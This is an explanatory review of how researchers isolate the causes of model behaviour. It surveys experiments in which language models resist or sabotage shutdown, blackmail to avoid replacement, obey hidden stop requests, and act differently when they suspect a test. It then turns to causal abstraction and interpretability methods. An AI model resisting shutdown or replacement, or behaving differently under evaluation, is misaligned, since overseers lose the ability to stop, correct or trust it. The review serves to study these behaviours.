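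The type of harm may matter even less for a model's ability to write harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) concludes that models produce different types of harmful text through a shared mechanism. If so, a researcher might need several variables to explain which requests a model classifies as harmful, but only one to explain how it writes a harmful reply.

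## Rival explanations of models that resist shutdown

In 2025, researchers found that some language models interfered with a shutdown to keep working on a task. Some readers attributed this to a drive to survive, and others thought the models had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. The first results fit both explanations, because the shutdown would have both ended the model's operation and stopped it from finishing its task.

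### Palisade's experiments

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer running the model would soon shut down. Palisade recorded whether the model let this happen or interfered so that it could finish the problems.

OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. One of them, codex-mini, resisted in 47 percent of runs even when Palisade also told it to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished.

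A later paper by the same group covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they had no instruction to allow a shutdown. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

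### Removing the conflict between instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model counted as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The table shows how often it complied in 1,000 runs of each kind.

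| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7 |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84 |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100 |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100 |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task | 100 |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the conflict between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown explains the behavior better than a survival drive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for continuing.

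Gemini was scored as failing if it submitted its answers early or saved its work, even if it then let the computer shut down. The 7 percent in the first row therefore does not mean that Gemini resisted 93 percent of the time in Palisade's sense.

The third condition also changed two things at once. It ranked the instructions, and it told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to comply. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore come from explaining what compliance meant. The last row is better evidence because the model was told to shut down only after it had submitted its answers, so the shutdown instruction no longer conflicted with the task and the instructions didn't need ranking. A model that valued its own operation would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

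### The models and wordings for which resistance remained

Palisade's own tests of clearer wording had mixed results. According to Thorstad, an instruction in the user's message to allow a shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the message added that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 percent when the message said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

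When Palisade moved the explicit instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, most models resisted more. This is odd, because OpenAI trains its models to give system prompts priority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports resistance in as many as 97 percent of runs, even with such an instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their version of the experiment and found them less effective than their own. A one-week replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, had a similar result. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording in the system prompt and in 0 of 100 with wording modeled on DeepMind's, though the second result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

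Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reported in October 2025 on an update in which Palisade Research replied that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often don't eliminate it, and that models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions. In February 2026, Palisade described a robot, controlled by a language model, that also resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it.

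The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both think the models were largely trying to finish the task. In the discussion below Palisade's first post, a Palisade researcher wrote that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation of the results.

People still disagree about how worrying that is. One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that resisting shutdown for the sake of a task is exactly the danger, because almost any task goes better if the system doing it keeps running. One of the two replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much safer than a goal a model carries from one conversation to the next, because developers can limit the first kind with further instructions. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such instructions will keep working. Grok 4's behavior is some evidence that they don't always work now, though the model nearly always complied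 with the strongest wording.

### Separating the candidate causes

An experiment can separate these causes by changing one of them and holding the others fixed.

| Candidate cause | Change that would separate it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the model's operation | Say that the model will never run again, with no task left to finish | Only in part |
| Conflict between two instructions | Schedule the same shutdown for after the task | Yes; resistance disappeared |
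| Place of the instruction | Move the same sentence between the user's message and the system prompt | Yes; most models resisted more with it in the system prompt |
| Belief that it is in a test | Raise or lower the belief with the task and instructions fixed | Apparently only in other experiments |

The test of place doesn't fully isolate place, because moving a sentence to the system prompt also puts it before the task instead of beside it. Readers of Palisade's post suggested that order might matter. Swapping the order within a single message would test this.

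Warnings of permanent shutdown or replacement may increase resistance only when the instructions don't already produce full compliance. When Palisade warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's warning about replacement had no effect, but they gave it together with an instruction that already produced full compliance, which could have hidden a weak preference for continuing. When a reader of Palisade's post told models that they would earn points for allowing a shutdown, the "never run again" warning also made no appreciable difference.

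The missing experiment would keep the original instructions and give the warning about replacement after the task. The closest substitute may be Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which a reader cited in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. In a simulated company, most models attempted blackmail to avoid replacement even though they had no assigned goal and the new model would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

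Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, separated threat from an unfinished task in another way. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of questions on which it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing that system in the second. The rate was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2.

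Only the role changes, so the role must cause the difference. But a model that argued for whichever side it represented would score 100 percent even if it had no interest in its own survival. As a partial check, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge as outsiders. Models' answers in the replacement's role mostly matched their answers as outsiders, but the highest-scoring models' answers in the current system's role did not. A better control would have the model speak for a system other than itself.

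Models may resist a shutdown even when it doesn't threaten their own operation. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that models may be generally averse to harming other agents, or may be copying a human instinct to protect others.

### Doubt about who sent the request

A model may also keep working because it suspects that the shutdown request is fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven recent models. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of software tasks in progress and let the model check whether the request came from its authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the source of the tasks.

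They also ran a smaller set of tests without the check. In a third set, they hid a stop request in files or search results that the model read while working, and the right response was to ignore the request. The table gives results for five of the models on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Kept working, with check (%) | Kept working, no check (%) | Stopped for a hidden request (of 32) |
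|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |

Given the last column, much of the difference between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when neither can check the request looks like caution by Fable 5 and a readiness to obey anyone by Gemini. Without that column, Gemini would look safer. The first two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the version without the check also dropped a short reminder that came with each request.

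Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures in tests based on recorded conversations with software developers, since 61 percent of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The unfinished task seems to have mattered too. Models kept working after 2.7 percent of plain requests to stop, but after only 0.3 percent of messages saying that the team had canceled the task. Neither message mentions ending the model's operation, but the second removes the reason to finish. Nearly all of this gap comes from Qwen, which ignored or postponed 18.2 percent of the plain requests.

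### Belief in being tested

Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found this in 33 percent of the runs that failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the failures after they told the model to allow a shutdown. But far fewer runs failed in the second case, so the number of failures with this suspicion fell from about 307 to about 142. Rajamanoharan and Nanda give no figure for the runs that complied. If the suspicion was just as common in those runs, it may not have caused any failures.

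Suspecting a test could make a model more or less likely to resist shutdown. The model may try to get around the shutdown if it thinks the test is about solving puzzles, as Gemini's reasoning suggests, or comply to make a good impression if it thinks the test is about safety. Palisade's post mentions Anthropic's finding that models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. Manipulating whether a model believes it is in a test is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter also specifies what the model thinks the test measures.

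Migliarini and colleagues manipulated models' belief that they were being evaluated by adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt. In a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, the self-preservation rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent. In a version that answers immediately, it rose slightly, from 76.6 to 78.7 percent. The fall is weak evidence because the reasoning model's original rate had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between runs.

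The choice of contrast also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A model can be tested while in deployment, so "test" and "deployment" are not mutually exclusive values of one variable.

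Researchers can also use steering to try to change a model's belief that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary conversations in six models. They steered four of these models along it and scored how clearly the replies showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. The average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Without steering, at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies scored 0, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would score higher, with correlations below 0.19. An experimenter who only reads what a model writes could therefore miss the belief.

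Steering a model to believe it is being tested may change more than that belief. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a model with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of tests about as much as steering with features related to scheming. If the reverse also holds, steering a model to suspect a test might make it more eager to please, and that eagerness could itself affect how the model responds to a shutdown notice.

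Shutdown experiments are hard to disguise because the scenario itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses models for, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using recorded developer conversations. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for the developer conversations, close to the 0.81 for real use, and 0.98 for the Terminal-Bench transcripts. Models disobeyed more often on Terminal-Bench than in the developer conversations, but the two sets also differ in their tasks and in how the request arrives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing it is a test.

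### Behavioral categories named after motives

Calling a behavior "self-preservation" suggests its cause. If researchers use the term for every run in which a model keeps working after a shutdown notice, they also apply it to a model that continues only to finish its math problems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which makes a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", warns that choosing "keep" does not show a self-preservation motive or intention.

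"Resistance" has a similar problem. Biyani and colleagues found that in 77 percent of the failures in tests without a check, the model did not stop, refuse, or ask to postpone. Usually it carried on with the task. Some models treated a warning that they had nearly used up their budget as a reason to hurry, although the warning also told them to stop.

One reader objected to Palisade's word "sabotage" because it implies deliberate harm, and preferred a word like "bug". A Palisade researcher replied that systems can malfunction in many ways, and that actively disabling a shutdown mechanism without being told to is specific enough to call sabotage. That seems fair for those runs, but the word doesn't fit a model that ignores a shutdown notice. An experimenter who records "continued the task" and "interfered with the shutdown" separately doesn't have to assume a motive for either.

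### Pleading, delaying and asking for a backup

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) use the broadest category of shutdown resistance in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behavior in ways people wouldn't expect. One of their eight target behaviors, "resisting shutdown", includes pleading to continue, trying to delay the decision, refusing to confirm acceptance, appealing to the user's guilt, asking for a backup, and stating a wish to avoid shutdown.

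To measure resistance to shutdown, researchers sent a small trained model 80 messages about its own shutdown, and another model scored each reply. Clear resistance scored 1 point, qualified resistance 0.5 and a faint trace 0.2. An average of 0.1 could mean that 8 replies resisted clearly or that 40 showed a faint trace. The tested model could only write replies, so the score doesn't measure whether it would interfere with a real shutdown.

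A claim that some training data "causes shutdown resistance" implies that at least one item on the list will become more common in reply to messages like these, but not which one. Two datasets could have the same score even though one makes the model beg and the other makes it ask for a backup, and a remedy for the first might not work for the second.

The category may also measure something other than resistance. Ye and colleagues studied 64 of the datasets and found that 67 percent, or about 43, increased shutdown resistance, although they had selected only 8 for that behavior. They think this happened because the original model often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals, and training made it more willing to engage with the messages. If so, much of the measured effect is a change in how readily the model talks about itself. One could test this by asking the model about other changes,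 such as a new name, and checking whether the disclaimers disappear there too.

A broad category is still useful when any instance would be dangerous. Someone deciding whether to release a model may need to know only whether it would resist shutdown, not whether it would plead, bargain or refuse. Broad categories also make rare behavior easier to detect. If a model shows each of six kinds of resistance in 2 percent of its replies, and never two at once, checking 80 replies for only one kind would have a 20 percent chance of finding nothing. Checking them for all six would almost certainly find something. And if developers trained the model to stop pleading and it began to bargain instead, a test for pleading alone would wrongly suggest that the training had worked.

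This argument applies less well to some items on the list. Interfering with a shutdown is dangerous in a way that stating a preference to continue, when asked, is not. Counting both is reasonable for raising an alarm, but finding the cause requires knowing which occurred. Ye and colleagues' scoring model already writes a short reason for each score, so recording the kind of resistance as well would take almost no extra work.

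## Searching inside a model for its own variables

Different explanations often fit the same behavior. A model that keeps working after a shutdown notice may be protecting itself or finishing its task, and two programs can give the same answer to every question but compute it differently. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a neural network to studying the weather or an economy, because each has very many small, densely connected parts. Unlike a meteorologist, a researcher studying a network can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. The researcher can therefore look for variables in the model's own computation rather than take them from an experimenter's vocabulary.

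### The case for looking inside

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher writes a simple causal model that might explain the network's behavior and matches each variable in the model to some part of the network. The researcher then changes those parts and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. If it always does, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

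To state this exactly, let τ be a rule that translates states of the network into values of the simple model's variables. For every intervention i on the network and the matching intervention j on the simple model,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the simple model after j.

Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the simple model. The translation usually discards detail by treating many network states as the same value of a variable, much as the causal partition groups inputs.

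Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a strong argument for choosing variables this way. If an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, a researcher can find out what would happen if any of the algorithm's variables changed by making the corresponding change in the network. The variables can also explain mistakes. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes are the same, and one of its internal variables takes the value "same" for two different shapes. That explains the wrong answer better than a record of the input and output does.

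Such variables may also help predict what the network will do with new inputs. A network that compares two shapes through a general variable for sameness should also be able to compare two arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which locating a model's variables helped predict its behavior on unfamiliar versions of a task.

### A network that adds three numbers

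Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate their test with a network that receives three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The network might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a. Both methods give the right answer for all 1,000 possible inputs, so changing only the input cannot show which one the network uses.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. They then run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 7), and record the activations at one location. Finally, they run the base input again with the recorded activations swapped in at that location, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.

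If the location stores a + b, the swap changes its value from 3 to 9. The network then adds the base input's third number and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the location stores b + c, the swap changes its value from 5 to 12, and the network outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

| What the location stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| b | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
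| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |

The experimenter has to choose the source input with care. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6), but that source gives 12 under both hypotheses (9 + 3 and 1 + 11). The hypotheses agree whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount. The source (4, 5, 7) separates them, giving 12 under one and 13 under the other, but a location that stored a + c would also produce 13. Experimenters therefore test many pairs of inputs.

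Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the output the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that a location stores a + b, and the pairs are random. If the hypothesis is true, the accuracy is 100 percent. If the location really stores b + c, the accuracy is 6.7 percent, because a and c change by the same amount from one input to the other in that share of pairs.

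Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to two networks that judged how pairs of logically complicated sentences were related. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88 percent of the time, and the other 46 percent. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers, but gave no evidence that the other network did.

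### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons that held those two intermediate results, but they found the results after rotating the network's activation space.

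Rotating the space means describing the same activations with a new set of axes. One coordinate can then represent a value that no single neuron represents. Distributed alignment search is a method for learning which rotation to use. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces a few of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

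The search makes the test less independent of the hypothesis because it is optimized to make the hypothesis succeed. A sufficiently flexible search might therefore succeed even if the hypothesis is false.

### How any algorithm can fit a network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is severe. A rotation is a simple kind of map from activations to variables. If researchers allow maps of any complexity, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

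- The possible inputs form a list, however long, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, though some can fail. They show that, if one ignores rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers (the usual design for language models) before training.

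The adding network roughly illustrates why the result holds. Suppose the network adds b and c first. Each input still produces distinctive activations, so a complicated map can work like a lookup table that pairs the activations for (1, 2, 3) with the value a + b = 3. When the experimenter changes that value to 9, the map can convert it into whatever activations make the later layers output 12, so the network passes the test for a + b without ever computing it.

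Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such maps in practice. They used a small three-layer network for the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, such as rotations, accuracy for the intermediate comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored them. With more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

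They also used Pythia, a family of language models, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names recur. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these results on untrained models go beyond it.

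Flexible maps did not always succeed. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the answer from the copy. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, perhaps because even the most flexible map was too small. A map that exists in theory may therefore be hard to learn.

### Simple maps and new inputs

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small networks do. But if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

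One answer is to defend the restriction to linear maps. Later layers can easily read information that a network stores linearly, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores any other way. The Pythia results also give the restriction some support. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance as it learned the task, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task instead of revealing how the model does it.

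Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that all these algorithms explain it well. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with inputs that were not used to find the map. Sutter and colleagues' own results show why this requirement is useful. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. If the map had captured how the model keeps track of repeated names, changing the names should not have mattered.

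This second answer is better because it tests a map by what it can predict instead of excluding classes of maps in advance. But someone still has to decide which new inputs a variable should cover. For Pythia, these might be new names, new sentence patterns or other languages, and a variable could pass with new names but fail with the others. The same difficulty arose with Sophie the pigeon, where the proportional cause depended on whether the possibilities included tickling. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions of causal abstraction suits which situation.

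### What a single score leaves out

A hypothesis with an accuracy of 78 percent could be slightly wrong everywhere, or right for most inputs and badly wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by sorting inputs according to whether the hypothesis works for them.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to work out whether "(p and q) or r" is true, where p, q and r are simple statements about the input. The model was right 99.7 percent of the time. They then tested the hypothesis that a certain location in the model stores the final answer. The hypothesis was about 78 percent accurate.

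To find out why, they linked two inputs if swapping activations in either direction gave the predicted output. They then looked for groups in which at least 98 percent of the possible links existed. The inputs fell into two groups, one in which p and q were both true and one in which they were not. Swaps usually worked within a group but often failed between groups.

A location that stores only r would produce this pattern. When p and q are not both true, the final answer is the same as r, so swapping r has the same effect as swapping the answer. When both are true, the answer is "true" whatever r is. The hypothesis therefore fails only in half of the swaps between the two groups. If p, q and r are each true half the time, 3/8 of random pairs cross between the groups, so the expected accuracy is 1 − 3/16, or about 81 percent, which is close to the 78 percent observed.

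Li, Tan and colleagues then added "p and q" to their hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which revealed p as another variable. They eventually recovered the whole formula. This is encouraging because the failures of a crude variable showed how to divide it. But the researchers had written the formula themselves, so they could easily recognize the groups. In an ordinary language model, the groups might be as hard to describe as the faint noise that changes an image classifier's answer.

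A faulty description can also score high. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with a known correct high-level description, including a gas, a predator-prey population, and a computer chip. In six further experiments, they planted faults in the descriptions, and interchange intervention accuracy detected the faults in only two.

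Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It also disturbs the parts of a system that a description treats as irrelevant, to check whether they matter. Versions of the measure without this check missed two.

Rarer errors take more interventions to find. In a transformer built to rank numbers, Méloux and colleagues planted an error that affected one input in every n, and needed about 2.5n interventions to detect it 95 percent of the time. At that rate, an error affecting one prompt in a thousand would take about 2,500 interventions to find.

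The new measure does not solve the problem of flexible maps, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the correct maps for their ten systems by hand, but someone studying an unfamiliar network has to find a map and could still make one complicated enough to pass.

### Starting without an algorithm

Distributed alignment search requires researchers to write an algorithm before they study the model, so it may find only the variables they already had in mind. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) requires them only to list the possible answers and state how a swap should change them, without specifying how the model reaches an answer.

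For example, a model is asked what color coconuts are and given four colors labeled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the right answer. Swapping in its value from a question whose right answer is fourth should change the model's answer from C to A. A computer then searches for a small set of directions in the model's activations where the swap has this effect. The search doesn't require an answer key, because the target comes from the model's own probabilities for the four labels.

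With the same data and amount of training, this method did about as well as distributed alignment search, and it was better at following the model's mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on science questions, including 111 pairs in which it had answered the source question wrongly. Swapping directions learned from the model's own probabilities transferred the wrong answer in 85.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 72.1 percent for directions learned from the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task, so they are poor evidence of the model's variables when the model gets the task wrong.

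The experiments also show that "position of the right answer" is an adequate variable when the options are labeled with letters but an incomplete one when they are labeled with digits. Muratore and Mathis learned directions for position from questions with letter labels, and then used digits as labels in some questions. Swapping from a question with digits into one with letters worked for at least 92 percent of pairs. Swapping from letters into digits worked for less than half, although the model answered 95 percent of the questions with digits correctly. Its answers to those questions must therefore depend partly on something else.

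The method worked less well for some variables, such as whether an addition involves carrying a digit. Its best accuracy on that variable was 46 percent in Gemma and 64 percent in a Llama model, where random directions gave 26 percent. The search may have missed the right directions, or the models may not add by carrying as people do on paper. Muratore and Mathis also warn that a successful set of directions may not be the only one that works.

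Sparse autoencoders, which learn only to reconstruct a model's activations, require researchers to specify even less in advance. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small.

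In one experiment, researchers added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder had been missing that information. If it made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had. They found many features of both kinds. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

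Larger autoencoders also divide and combine features. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder. Features might combine because training rewards having few active at once. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, with only "blue square" active. Training favors the nine combinations even though they add no new information.

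To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The parts were often easy to interpret but captured only about 55 percent of the variation among the original features. They also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no one size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two fairly small models, so their results do not show that a model has no true features.

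The grain of these features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, which the researcher chooses. With autoencoders of another size, the refusal study might have found a different shared core. An autoencoder's features are best treated as candidate variables. If a model refuses every request about blue things, "blue" is the proportional variable and "blue square" is too specific, but "blue" is too general if the model refuses only requests about blue squares. The autoencoder can supply both features, but researchers have to look at what the model does to choose between them.

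### Why the behavior has to come first

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that what researchers can learn about a model depends on how they interact with it. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetized, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if tone and topic always change together in a set of texts, analyzing those texts cannot show whether a model represents them separately. Several explanations then fit the evidence equally well, and only a new kind of intervention or a further assumption can narrow them down.

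Researchers often use language that suggests a narrower set. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the insides of models in 50 papers, and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. For example, a paper may call something "the circuit" for a behavior after showing only that changing it affects the behavior. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this wording may simply be customary in the field.

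How narrow the set needs to be depends on the purpose. Finding a group of directions that together carry a concept may be enough to steer a model, but Joshi and colleagues think that editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements.

Knowing all of a network's activations would not be enough to determine the grain of its variables. Suppose the adding network stores a + b at some location, and an experimenter records only whether its final answer is odd or even. The hypothesis that the location stores a + b passes every interchange intervention, but so does the hypothesis that it stores only whether a + b is odd. By the criterion of proportionality, the coarser variable is better. If the experimenter records the exact answer instead, the coarser hypothesis fails, because it can't distinguish a sum of 12 from a sum of 14, which are both even. The network and its activations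 are the same in both experiments, and only the behavioral category has changed.

If a researcher tried to avoid choosing a behavior by counting every difference in the output, including small changes in the probability of each possible next word, almost every prompt would get its own value. The strict version of proportionality has the same result.
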